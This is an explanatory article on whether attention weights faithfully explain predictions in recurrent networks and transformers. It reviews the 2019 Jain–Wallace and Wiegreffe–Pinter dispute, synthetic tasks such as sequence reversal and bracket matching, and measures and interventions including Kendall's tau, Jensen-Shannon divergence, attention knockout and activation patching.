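# Whether attention weights explain predictions in transformers trained on synthetic tasks

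## Attention weights and tasks with a known solution

Attention lets a neural network use information from other positions in a sequence when it performs the computation at one position. The network gives each position it draws on an attention weight between 0 and 1, and these weights add up to 1. The weights are easy to display as a heat map over a sentence, and many researchers came to treat the words with the most weight as the reason for the prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, disputed that interpretation, and Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to much of their argument.

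Most of the evidence on both sides came from natural text, where there is no reference answer for which words a network relied on. If a network classifies a film review as negative, it may have relied on the word "waste" or on a combination of words that no reader would pick out. Synthetic tasks come closer to providing a reference answer. These are artificial tasks whose inputs and correct outputs come from a known rule, such as reversing a sequence or checking whether brackets match. How much this helps depends on exactly what is known, and people who say that "the solution is known" do not always mean the same thing.

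### How an attention head works

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the architecture that most language models now use. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, parts of words or single symbols) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the sequence. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. The running sum at a position is its residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) preferred this term to "embedding" in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, partly because the vector at a position often comes to hold information about other tokens too.

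An attention head is the unit that carries information from one position to another. For a single reading position the computation runs like this:

1. The head multiplies the vector at the reading position by a trained matrix to get a query. It multiplies the vector at every source position by two further trained matrices to get a key and a value vector.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key (multiply entry by entry, then add) and divides by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a key. This gives one score per source position. Without the division, long keys would tend to produce very large scores, and the softmax in the next step barely responds to small changes at that end of its range, which hampers training.
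3. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total.
4. The head multiplies each value vector by its attention weight and adds up the products.
5. A last trained matrix converts this weighted sum into the head's output, which goes into the residual stream at the reading position.

With the queries, keys and value vectors of all positions stacked into matrices Q, K and V, Vaswani and colleagues write steps 2 to 4 in one line:

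Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

The softmax part is the attention pattern, a matrix with a row for each reading position and a column for each source position.

Take a head that has to reverse the sequence A B C D. The correct output is D C B A, so reading position 1 needs the token at source position 4, reading position 2 needs the token at source position 3, and in general position i needs position 5 − i. All the numbers that follow are invented. Let keys have four entries, so that √d_k = 2, and let the key at position j have a 1 in entry j and zeros elsewhere, whatever the token. The query at reading position 1 is (0, 0, 0, 7.7). Its dot products with the four keys are 0, 0, 0 and 7.7, and the scores after division are 0, 0, 0 and 3.85. Since e⁰ = 1 and e to the power 3.85 is about 47, the total is 50, and the weights come to 1/50, 1/50, 1/50 and 47/50. At the other reading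 positions the 7.7 sits in entry 3, 2 or 1 of the query. The full attention pattern, with the weight on the needed token in bold:

| Reading position | Source 1 (A) | Source 2 (B) | Source 3 (C) | Source 4 (D) | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | **0.94** | D |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | **0.94** | 0.02 | C |
| 3 | 0.02 | **0.94** | 0.02 | 0.02 | B |
| 4 | **0.94** | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | A |

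The bold cells mark the gold positions, which are the input positions that determine a given output under the task's rule.

Suppose the value vector for A is (1, 0, 0, 0), the one for B is (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. The weighted sum at reading position 1 is then (0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.94), and its largest entry corresponds to D. The residual stream at that position still holds the input token A, but this doesn't affect the output as long as the head writes its result into different entries of the vector and the network's output step reads only those.

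A head computes its attention weights without using the value vectors. Elhage and colleagues emphasize that where a head reads from is separate from what it copies. If a position's value vector were all zeros, a weight of 0.94 on that position would add nothing to the head's output.

In this example, every position can read every other. Models that generate text block later positions with a mask, which sets their scores to minus infinity and so their weights to 0. Such a model would write the reversed copy after the input, and the reading positions would be those where it writes, but the arithmetic would stay the same.

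Transformers have several heads in each layer, each with its own matrices, and the outputs of the heads add up in the residual stream. Between attention layers, a feed-forward network processes each position separately. Even a toy transformer with two layers and four heads per layer has eight attention patterns for one input, and it is not obvious which of them to examine. Information can also pass through intermediate positions. If position 2 gives weight 0.9 to position 1 in the first layer, and position 3 gives weight 0.9 to position 2 in the second, the first token can affect the output at position 3 even if position 3 gives it no weight in either layer.

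### The attention layer in the 2019 dispute

Jain and Wallace mainly studied a different kind of network, the BiLSTM. A BiLSTM is a recurrent network that processes a sentence word by word, once forwards and once backwards, and updates a running state as it goes. This produces a hidden state h_t for every word t. One attention layer scores the hidden states, applies the softmax and forms the weighted sum Σ α_t h_t, where α_t is the attention weight of word t. A final layer turns this sum into a prediction. A film review of 179 words gets a single row of 179 weights, and only the weighted sum and the final layer separate them from the prediction.

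In a recurrent network with attention, the hidden states already mix information from different words before the attention layer weights them. This makes the weights difficult to interpret, even though the network looks easier to interpret than a transformer. The state at "waste" may carry information about any other word in the review, so weight on that state is not the same as weight on that word. Jain and Wallace suspected that this was why attention weights agreed poorly with other measures of importance in their recurrent networks. Agreement was much better in simpler networks without recurrence.

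A transformer has no recurrent channel, so attention is the only part of it that moves information between positions, as Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. Blocking the right attention links can therefore cut a token off completely, whereas editing the attention weights alone in a BiLSTM cannot. But a transformer's lower attention layers still mix information from different tokens, so a weight in an upper layer falls on a mixture, as it does in a BiLSTM. Weight on a position amounts to weight on the token there only in the first layer. It would therefore be hasty to assume either that the 2019 results apply to transformers or that they don't.

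This also matters when reading the early work on synthetic tasks. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained GRUs, another recurrent design, rather than transformers to copy sequences, reverse them and swap neighbouring tokens.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Part of the 2019 dispute was about the word "explanation". In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two properties that earlier papers had often conflated. A faithful explanation correctly reports what produced the prediction, while a plausible explanation is convincing to people, whether or not it is faithful. Jain and Wallace were testing for faithfulness. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied, among other things, that some accepted definitions of explanation require only plausibility, and that under those definitions a second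 explanation does not refute the first.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system whose explanations are useful but not faithful. It highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because convincing highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would not show how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that strict faithfulness is attainable, since any explanation simplifies what it explains. They want a graded notion instead, in which an explanation can be faithful enough for a particular model on a particular task or kind of input.

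One of their guidelines is awkward for anyone who uses synthetic tasks. They advise against testing faithfulness with gold labels that humans provide, because such labels record what a model *should* do. The head in the worked example puts 0.94 on the gold position, which looks right to a person who knows the rule for reversal, but so far that makes it only plausible. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) takes a definition from the researcher Camburu which says that a correct argument for solving the task is independent of the model's decision-making process.

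Is the answer key useless, then? No, but one has to ask what it is a key to.

### What one can know in advance

The simplest form of known solution is a list of gold positions, the input tokens that each correct output must depend on. In reversal, the first output depends only on the last input token. Pruthi and colleagues chose their synthetic tasks because, for any output token, "we precisely know the input tokens responsible". When the task is to swap neighbours, for instance, output 1 comes from input 2 and output 2 from input 1. Gold positions do not show how the information travels through the network, or explain why the network gives a wrong output.

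A task algorithm is a procedure known to solve the task, whether or not any given model uses it. The standard example is a procedure for recognising a Dyck language, the set of correctly nested strings of one or more types of bracket. With round and square brackets, [()] is in the language but ([)] is not, because the round bracket closes while the square one inside it is still open. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe the usual procedure in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*. It uses a stack, a list whose items are added and removed only at the top. Each opening bracket goes on the stack, and each closing bracket removes the top item, which must be of the same type. The number of items on the stack is the depth. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, give the example ([{}]), where the depth after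 each symbol is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. Experiments often cap the depth, for instance at 10.

A network trained on such strings cannot reliably predict whether another bracket will open, but it can predict the type of the next closing bracket, because at most one type is ever legal. After [( the only legal closing bracket is the round one, and after [() it is the square one. The gold position is the most recent unclosed opening bracket, the top of the stack, and an attention pattern in which each position attends to that bracket is called stack-like. Gold positions are slightly less clear-cut here than in reversal, because changing a bracket in the middle of a string can change which opening bracket is the most recent unclosed one. In reversal, changing B in A B C D never changes the first output.

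A task can also have more than one algorithm. With a single type of bracket, an algorithm can replace the stack with a running count of opening minus closing brackets, checking that the count never drops below zero and ends at zero. A wrong rule may also fit all the training data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of round brackets. Every training string either was correctly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could reach a perfect score by checking the nesting or by merely comparing the two totals. Strings like )(() separate the two rules because they have equal numbers of each bracket but incorrect nesting. On such strings, some of the trained networks behaved as if they checked the nesting and others as if they compared totals. Knowing the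 task algorithm therefore did not tell the researchers which rule any one network had learned.

A model's algorithm is the procedure that its parameters carry out. The algorithm is known in advance only if someone builds it into the parameters, and then the purpose of each attention step is known too. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that takes a program in RASP, a small programming language for describing transformer computations, and produces the weights of a transformer that executes it. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) constructs a transformer by hand to check strings with one bracket type and a maximum depth of 2. Its first stage marks every adjacent matching pair, and its second stage ignores the marked brackets and marks the pairs that are now adjacent. In (()()), the first stage marks the two inner pairs and the second marks the outer pair. If any bracket is left unmarked at the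 end, the string is invalid.

Researchers can also recover an algorithm from a network after training. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) reports a program recovered from a one-layer, one-head transformer trained on depth-two brackets. The program reproduces the network's outputs with a match accuracy of 1.00. However, researchers have to establish the algorithm separately for each trained network, and matching outputs are weaker evidence than having built the network to implement a known algorithm.

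If a trained transformer's attention weights line up with the gold positions, or with the steps of a stack, they match what a person who knows the task would expect. Whether they are faithful depends on the model's algorithm, which researchers can identify only through further analysis, usually by changing parts of the computation and observing the effects.

### Measures

Attention mass is the total attention weight on a chosen set of positions. At reading position 1 of the reversal example, the mass on source positions 3 and 4 is 0.02 + 0.94 = 0.96. This figure should be compared with a baseline such as uniform attention, which gives every available position the same weight. Uniform attention would put 0.25 on the gold position in a sequence of four tokens, but only about 0.03 in a sequence of 32.

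Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same items. It is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If attention ranks four words 1, 2, 3, 4 and another measure ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, five of the six pairs agree and tau is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Jain and Wallace used tau to compare attention weights with two standard measures of a word's importance. The gradient is the sensitivity of the output to a small change in the word, and leave-one-out is the change in the output when the word is deleted. They conceded that irrelevant words can add noise to tau, which could be a serious problem on synthetic tasks. If two rankings of four positions both put the gold position first but order the other three in opposite ways, tau is (3 − 3)/6 = 0, even though the rankings agree on the only position that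 matters.

Total variation distance measures how far apart two predictions are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities:

TVD(p, q) = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|

A shift from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.3) gives ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. The range runs from 0 to 1.

For the distance between two sets of attention weights, both sides of the 2019 dispute used the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It compares each set with the average m of the two:

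JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where KL(p‖m) = Σ p_i ln(p_i / m_i)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two sets of attention weights reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, when no position has nonzero weight in both. Replacing the first row of the reversal pattern, (0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.94), with uniform attention gives a divergence of 0.28 from the original row. Moving the 0.94 from source position 4 to source position 1 gives 0.57.

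### Interventions

Attention knockout blocks attention from one reading position to one source position and measures the change in the output. Geva and colleagues set the score of that link to minus infinity before the softmax, in every head of the layer. In the reversal example, blocking the link from reading position 1 to source position 4 changes the weights from (0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.94) to (0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0), and the D entry of the weighted sum falls from 0.94 to 0. Setting the score to zero instead would leave the gold position with a weight of 0.25, because e⁰ is 1.

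As the example shows, a knockout also raises every other weight in the row, which may cause some of the damage. Sharma and colleagues therefore compare the effects of blocking the gold link and blocking a random one. Blocking a link in one layer may also miss information that crosses in another. In the 48-layer language model GPT-2, Geva and colleagues blocked windows of nine layers at a time.

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run into another to test whether the answer changes with it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. For reversal, a researcher might run the network on A B C D and save the output of one head at reading position 1, then run it on A B C E, where the correct first output is E, and replace that head's output with the saved one. If the network now produces D, the patched state was sufficient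 to change the answer from E to D. Researchers often express the result as a recovery rate. If the probability of D is 0.95 in the first run, 0.05 in the second and 0.77 after patching, the patch has recovered (0.77 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05) = 80% of the difference.

The copying can also go from the altered run into the original one, which tests whether the state was *necessary* for the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two directions are not interchangeable. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, corrupting one changes nothing, but restoring one is enough to recover the answer. If the answer needs both heads, corrupting one breaks it, and restoring only one doesn't help. Knockouts need the same caution, because a link whose removal has no effect may be unused or may have a backup.

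Patching also detects only what differs between the two inputs. A B C D and A B C E differ in their last token, so the experiment can locate where the network stores that token. Both inputs have four tokens and require the same reversal, so patching would miss the computation that determines which position to read, even if the answer depended heavily on it.

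## The case against attention weights as explanations

In one example from *Attention is not Explanation*, a recurrent network gives a negative film review a positivity score of 0.01. Its attention weights highlight the word "waste", which suggests that this word was the main reason for the low score. Jain and Wallace then searched for other attention weights, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. They found a set that highlights entirely different words, including "was", and also gives a score of 0.01. Those weights alone would suggest that "was" was the main reason. The two words can't both be the main reason, and the prediction gives no grounds for preferring one set of weights to the other.

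Jain and Wallace argue that if a heat map really shows why a network made its prediction, attention weights should have two properties:

1. They should agree with other measures of how much each word matters.
2. Different weights should lead to a different prediction. If they don't, the alternative weights explain the prediction just as well.

The strongest argument against attention weights as explanations is Jain and Wallace's finding that attention often failed both of these tests. Either failure alone could be explained away. When attention disagrees with another measure, the other measure may be wrong. When a prediction survives a change of weights, there may have been several sufficient reasons for it. But neither explanation accounts for both failures.

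It rests on experiments from 2019, and none of the networks in them was a transformer.

### The networks and the bAbI stories

Jain and Wallace varied the encoder, the part of the network that turns words into hidden states before the attention layer weights them. They used three types. The first was a recurrent encoder, a BiLSTM. The second was a convolutional encoder, which mixed each word only with its neighbours, in windows of up to seven words. The third, which they call the averaging encoder, transformed each word separately, so words were mixed only in the attention layer.

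They trained these networks on three kinds of task. The classification tasks included film reviews, news topics and diagnoses in hospital discharge notes. In the inference task, the networks predicted whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The question-answering tasks used CNN news articles and bAbI, a set of artificial stories with a vocabulary of 40 words.

The bAbI stories matter most here because a known rule determines both the answer and the sentences that support it. Task 1 needs one supporting sentence, task 2 needs two and task 3 needs three, and the average story grows from 8 words to 67 and then 421. *Universal Transformers* (2018) prints a typical task 2 story, in which Sandra journeyed to the hallway, and Mary went to the bathroom, took the apple there and dropped it. The question is where the apple is, and to answer it a solver has to combine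 Mary's move with what she did with the apple.

### Agreement with gradients and leave-one-out

For every test input, Jain and Wallace computed Kendall's tau between attention and each of their two standard measures, gradients and leave-one-out. They held the attention weights fixed when they computed the gradients. With the recurrent encoder, the correlations with gradients were mostly around or below 0.5. The bAbI figures were lower still:

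| bAbI task | Accuracy, recurrent encoder | Mean tau with gradients, recurrent encoder | Mean tau with gradients, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.76 |

An earlier version of the paper gave 0.32, 0.25 and 0.28 for the recurrent encoder, and 0.35, 0.32 and 0.24 for leave-one-out. So the exact values are not very stable, but they are low in both versions.

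The recurrent network got about half of the task 2 questions and more than a third of the task 3 questions wrong, which limits what anyone can infer from those tasks. The low accuracy wasn't limited to one training run. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) reports that a similar network reached 99.1% on task 1 but only 40.1% on task 2 and 47.7% on task 3. A faithful explanation has to account for wrong answers too, so the low correlations are still some evidence against attention as an explanation. But they can't show that attention misrepresents a known algorithm, because these networks had not learned a procedure that reliably solves the task. Task 1 is the only task where a low correlation comes from a recurrent network that gets the answers right.

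The table's best result for attention is in the averaging column, where agreement is highest, but the averaging encoder cannot represent who went where and so cannot solve even task 1. Swapping the two names in the story "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the kitchen." changes the correct answer to "Where is Sandra?" An encoder that treats each word separately gives the attention layer the same collection of vectors for both stories, so the network gives the same answer both times and must be wrong once. Mohankumar and colleagues' comparable network without context scored 42% on task 1.

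Some of that agreement is also built into the measurement. Let c = Σ α_s h_s be the weighted sum of hidden states, with α_s the attention weight on position s. Because Jain and Wallace held the weights fixed, the chain rule gives the gradient of the output y with respect to word t as

∂y/∂x_t = Σ_s α_s · (∂y/∂c) · (∂h_s/∂x_t)

With the averaging encoder, the hidden state h_s depends only on word s, so every term except s = t vanishes and the gradient contains α_t as a factor. Words with large weights therefore tend to have large gradients. With a recurrent encoder, all the terms remain. A word with almost no attention weight can have a large gradient because a heavily weighted state elsewhere in the sentence carries information about that word.

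Holding the attention weights fixed can also leave out part of a word's influence in bAbI. In a story about John and Sandra, the word "Sandra" may matter mainly because it steers attention to the right place name, and a gradient computed with fixed weights misses that effect. Jain and Wallace defend the choice on the grounds that a heat map shows a fixed amount of attention to each word, and the gradient then measures how much the word matters given that amount. This is reasonable, but it means the 0.23 figure compares attention with only one of the two ways a word can influence the answer.

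The low correlations are evidence against reading a heat map as a ranking of words, but weaker evidence against the narrower claim that attention weights show which hidden states the network relied on.

### Gradients and leave-one-out as the standard

The first property assumes that the other measures are good enough to judge attention by. Jain and Wallace say they do not regard gradients and leave-one-out as ground truth, but that consistent disagreement with several such measures should worry anyone who relies on attention. They also point out that, in the recurrent network, the two measures agree with each other more than either agrees with attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average. This would be hard to explain if both were mostly noise.

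*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with five newer attribution methods, which score each input word by its importance to a prediction. For a BiLSTM built like Jain and Wallace's, the methods had an average tau of 0.43 with one another and 0.18 with attention. For DistilBERT, a small pretrained transformer, the averages were 0.11 with one another and 0.17 with attention combined across layers. Attention was therefore an outlier in the recurrent network but not in the transformer, where the other methods also agreed little with one another.

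Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop grading explanations by agreement unless they have a true ranking to compare with. A follow-up, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), makes the same point about attention, arguing that researchers shouldn't expect it to match methods that don't match each other. Chaszczewicz (2023) objects in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that judging explanations by agreement assumes that one of the methods is nearly ideal.

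Whether attention agrees with a measure of word importance can depend on which measure is used. On bAbI task 3, Mohankumar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.39 between attention and plain gradients, but −0.01 between attention and integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. They used Pearson correlation, which compares the sizes of the scores and not just their order, because they considered tau misleading when many words have weights near zero. On task 1, their Pearson correlation with plain gradients was 0.56, while Jain and Wallace found a tau of 0.23 for a similar network.

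These results show that the methods disagree, but not which method is wrong. Finding that out requires a network whose workings are known. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the parameters of four small recurrent networks by hand and applied gradients and other attribution methods to them. One network uses a stack to predict the next legal closing bracket, round or square, so a good attribution method should give its highest score to the last unclosed opening bracket.

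Plain gradients, integrated gradients and a third gradient-based method gave every bracket a score of zero on every input. The network stores brackets by passing large numbers through the tanh function, which is almost flat at both ends. For example, tanh(10) and tanh(10.1) are both very nearly 1, while tanh(−10) is very nearly −1. A slight change to a bracket therefore has no effect on the output, although replacing it with the other type would change the answer. Occlusion, which blanks out one symbol at a time and so resembles leave-one-out, sometimes picked out the right bracket, but in other strings it missed that bracket or highlighted a wrong one.

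Another of Hao's networks shows how leave-one-out can fail when the input is redundant. The network checks whether a string contains one of four pairs of letters in order, possibly with gaps between them. One of the pairs is "a then b". In the string aacb, blanking out either a leaves the other to complete the pair, so both get a score of zero. Blanking out both would change the answer, because the string would then contain none of the four pairs. A film review with two damning sentences could pose the same problem.

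Suppose a network trained on brackets put all its attention weight on the last unclosed opening bracket and copied the type from there. If its gradients were as flat as those in Hao's stack network, they would supply no ranking, and attention would fail the first test even though the weights identified the bracket that determined the output. Hao's networks have no attention layer, though, and hand-set parameters can make gradients flatter than training would. The result shows that gradients can fail on a task with a known solution, but not that they failed on bAbI.

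Some standards for explanations are better than agreement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, describes a protocol by Bastings and colleagues. Researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, such as a word that gives away the label, and verify that the trained network uses it. Then they check whether an explanation ranks that word near the top. Jain and Wallace had no confirmation of what any of their networks relied on, so their correlations are weak evidence for or against faithfulness.

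### Shuffled and adversarial weights

The other two experiments need no outside standard. In the first, Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled the attention weights among positions 100 times for each input, keeping the hidden states fixed, and recorded the median change in the prediction. For the film review, the median change was 0.006. Across their datasets, they found many inputs where one word had a large weight but shuffling barely changed the prediction. One exception was a network that detected diabetes from hospital notes. When it predicted diabetes, shuffling changed the prediction a lot, probably because a few words such as "diabetic" are enough to identify the disease.

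Shuffling is a blunt tool, so they also searched for adversarial attention directly. Let α̂ be the network's own weights on input x, let α⁽¹⁾ to α⁽ᵏ⁾ be k alternatives, and let ŷ(x, α) be the prediction that results from weights α. The search solves this problem:

maximise Σᵢ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α̂) + [1 / (k(k − 1))] Σ_{i<j} JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾)

subject to TVD(ŷ(x, α⁽ⁱ⁾), ŷ(x, α̂)) ≤ ε for every i

The first sum increases as the alternatives move farther from the original weights, and the second increases as they move farther from one another. The constraint keeps the prediction almost unchanged, with ε = 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. In practice, Jain and Wallace replaced the limit with a penalty of 500 times any excess over ε. They often found alternatives close to the maximum divergence of 0.69. Finding them was only slightly harder when one word had a high weight.

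For bAbI they plot the results of both experiments but give no averages. They do report that every dataset, including the bAbI tasks, contained many inputs with a large attention weight for which a very different set of weights gave effectively the same output. They also print one example from task 1. The story is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. The network's largest weight falls on the second "garden". The adversarial weights shift attention to the first "garden", in the sentence about John, and the output changes by just 0.003.

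Under the task's rule, John's sentence is irrelevant, so the second heat map is an incorrect explanation of the answer, "garden". But both positions hold the word "garden", so a network that copies its answer from wherever it attends would give the same answer with either set of weights. Moving the weight to John's sentence would be a real test if he had gone to the kitchen instead. The example shows that other weights can produce the same answer, but it shows very little about whether the network used the original ones.

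Mohankumar and colleagues offer a more general explanation of why shuffling attention weights often doesn't change the prediction. If the hidden states are nearly alike, every weighted average of them is nearly the same. For example, suppose the two hidden states are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give an average of (1, 0.08), and swapping the weights gives (1, −0.08). The final layer may hardly distinguish the two. If the states are instead (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same swap changes the average much more, from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9).

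The similarity of an encoder's hidden states can be measured by taking the cosine between each state and the mean of all the states, then averaging over the input. Vectors that all point the same way score 1. Ordinary recurrent encoders scored between 0.43 and 0.77 across the datasets. Scores on the bAbI tasks were towards the lower end, at 0.56, 0.48 and 0.43, but randomly oriented vectors of the same size scored only 0.19, 0.12 and 0.07.

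Mohankumar and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that penalises similar hidden states. On bAbI task 1, the similarity between states fell from 0.56 to 0.07, accuracy rose slightly to 100%, and the Pearson correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.56 to 0.91. Across their datasets, shuffling the attention weights now changed the predictions substantially. The insensitivity to shuffling that Jain and Wallace had found therefore came at least partly from ordinary recurrent encoders, which spread a summary of the whole text over every position, and is not inherent to attention.

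Jain and Wallace concede that a network's own attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the adversarial weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter made this a main point of their reply. The argument still supports the claim that the weights aren't unique, so one can't say that a prediction in these networks required the weights shown in the heat map.

### Removing weights from trained classifiers

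*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tested a weaker claim, that the weights correctly rank the hidden states by their importance to the prediction, regardless of what information those states contain from other words. Serrano and Smith trained 24 classifiers on Yahoo Answers topics and on Amazon, Yelp and IMDB reviews. Some classifiers attended over all the words of a text and others over sentences, with a recurrent encoder, a convolutional encoder or none.

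Serrano and Smith set chosen attention weights to zero and scaled up the rest so that they summed to 1 again. They first compared removing the single largest weight with removing a random one. In the recurrent classifier with sentence-level attention for Yahoo Answers, the predicted topic changed only when the largest weight was removed in 8.7% of cases, and only when the random one was removed in 1.3%. So the largest weight tends to matter more, but in 89.6% of cases neither removal changed the decision. On the other three datasets this share was between 84% and 88%. Serrano and Smith suspect that the evidence is often spread over several sentences, any one of which would be enough.

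They then removed weights one at a time until the decision changed. If attention ranks the states well, removing the largest weights first should change the decision after few removals. They compared this order with a random order and with one based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. The attention order usually needed fewer removals than the random order. But in 10 of the 16 classifiers with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order on more than half of the test inputs. In all 16, the inputs on which the gradient order was faster outnumbered those on which the attention order was faster by at least 1.6 to 1.

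The objection to gradients as a standard is weak here, because Serrano and Smith use the gradient only to choose an order of removal, then test whether the decision changes. If a smaller set of removals changes the decision, the set chosen by attention weight is not the smallest, regardless of how the smaller set was found.

The encoder mattered in this experiment as well. Recurrent classifiers that attended over words often kept their decision until nearly all the attention weights had been removed, while convolutional ones changed theirs much earlier. Without an encoder, decisions changed even sooner, and attention ranked the states about as well as gradients did, or better. This fits Mohankumar and colleagues' account of recurrent encoders and makes the negative results look less general than the title *Attention is not Explanation* suggests.

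Serrano and Smith's conclusion is milder than that title. They write that attention "noisily predicts" the importance of what it weights and is "by no means a fail-safe indicator". They examined only the last attention layer of each classifier, and they say that results might differ for multi-headed attention and self-attention, two defining features of the transformer. Jain and Wallace tried the transformer's scaled dot product for computing the weights and got comparable results, but still with a single attention layer. They also left out tasks in which a network must produce a sequence, such as copying or reversal.

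## The case for attention weights as one explanation among several

Wiegreffe and Pinter were convinced by Jain and Wallace's finding that attention weights correlate only weakly with gradient and leave-one-out measures of importance, but they objected to the adversarial attention experiments.

Training adjusts an attention layer's parameters together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from those parameters, so they had not shown that any parameter setting would produce the adversarial weights, let alone that a single setting would do so across a whole test set. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore did not accept the adversarial weights as an equally valid explanation, and wanted to see a trained network that produced them.

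Their other objection is that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that attention weights offer *an* explanation of a prediction, not the only one. They also thought alternative weights were bound to exist. A binary classifier outputs a single number, while an average IMDb film review has 179 attention weights. Let s_t be the score that the final layer would give to hidden state t alone. The prediction then depends only on Σ α_t s_t. Keeping that sum fixed and the weights' total at 1 puts two linear constraints on 179 unknowns, which normally leaves 177 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the prediction. For example, if three hidden states score 2, 1 and 0, the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both give a sum of 1.

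The view that attention weights are one explanation among several is a good reply to anyone who treats alternative weights as a refutation. The network computed its prediction with one particular set of weights, even if other sets could have produced the same prediction. But this view is a poor defence of the usual reading of a heat map, in which the highlighted word is the reason for the prediction.

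After an early version of these objections appeared in a blog post, Jain and Wallace answered some of them in a revision of their paper. They argue that when several explanations exist, the model should highlight all of them, though they allow that some people may be content with one sufficient explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that if an explanation has to show how inputs lead to predictions, attention analysis does not explain a model that can produce very different weights for the same prediction. They therefore tested whether trained models can do this.

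### Four tests on recurrent classifiers

They ran four tests on BiLSTM classifiers, using six of the binary classification datasets from the earlier paper. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) with recall (the share of positive cases that the network finds). SST contains single sentences labelled by sentiment, and Diabetes and Anemia contain hospital discharge notes.

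| Dataset | BiLSTM, trained attention | BiLSTM, uniform attention | Word-by-word model, uniform weights | Word-by-word model, BiLSTM's weights | Word-by-word model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

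To test whether a task needs attention, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a uniform baseline, a second BiLSTM whose attention weights stayed equal. Scores fell clearly on Diabetes, slightly on IMDb, and by less than 0.01 on two news datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the news datasets, writing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and kept SST as a borderline case.

The remark is hasty because they trained the uniform network from scratch, so its hidden states could adapt to plain averaging. Its score shows how well a network can do without learned attention weights, but the original network may still have relied on its own. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) found that training with uniform attention lowered their IMDb classifier's accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, while imposing uniform weights on a classifier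 trained with ordinary attention lowered it by 6.3. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) raise the same objection to retraining tests in general. If a model relies on one feature and a retrained model does equally well with another, the test wrongly rules out the feature the original model used.

To measure how different two heat maps must be for the difference to matter, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks from different random seeds and compared their attention weights. On SST, the weights were surprisingly stable. On Diabetes, the weights for notes without the diagnosis varied fairly arbitrarily between seeds, which makes the large divergences in the earlier adversarial experiment less impressive for those notes. The comparison gives a baseline for judging differences between attention weights, but it provides little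 evidence about faithfulness. Two networks that reach the same answer through different computations should have different explanations, and all eight networks could also agree on weights that mislead in the same way.

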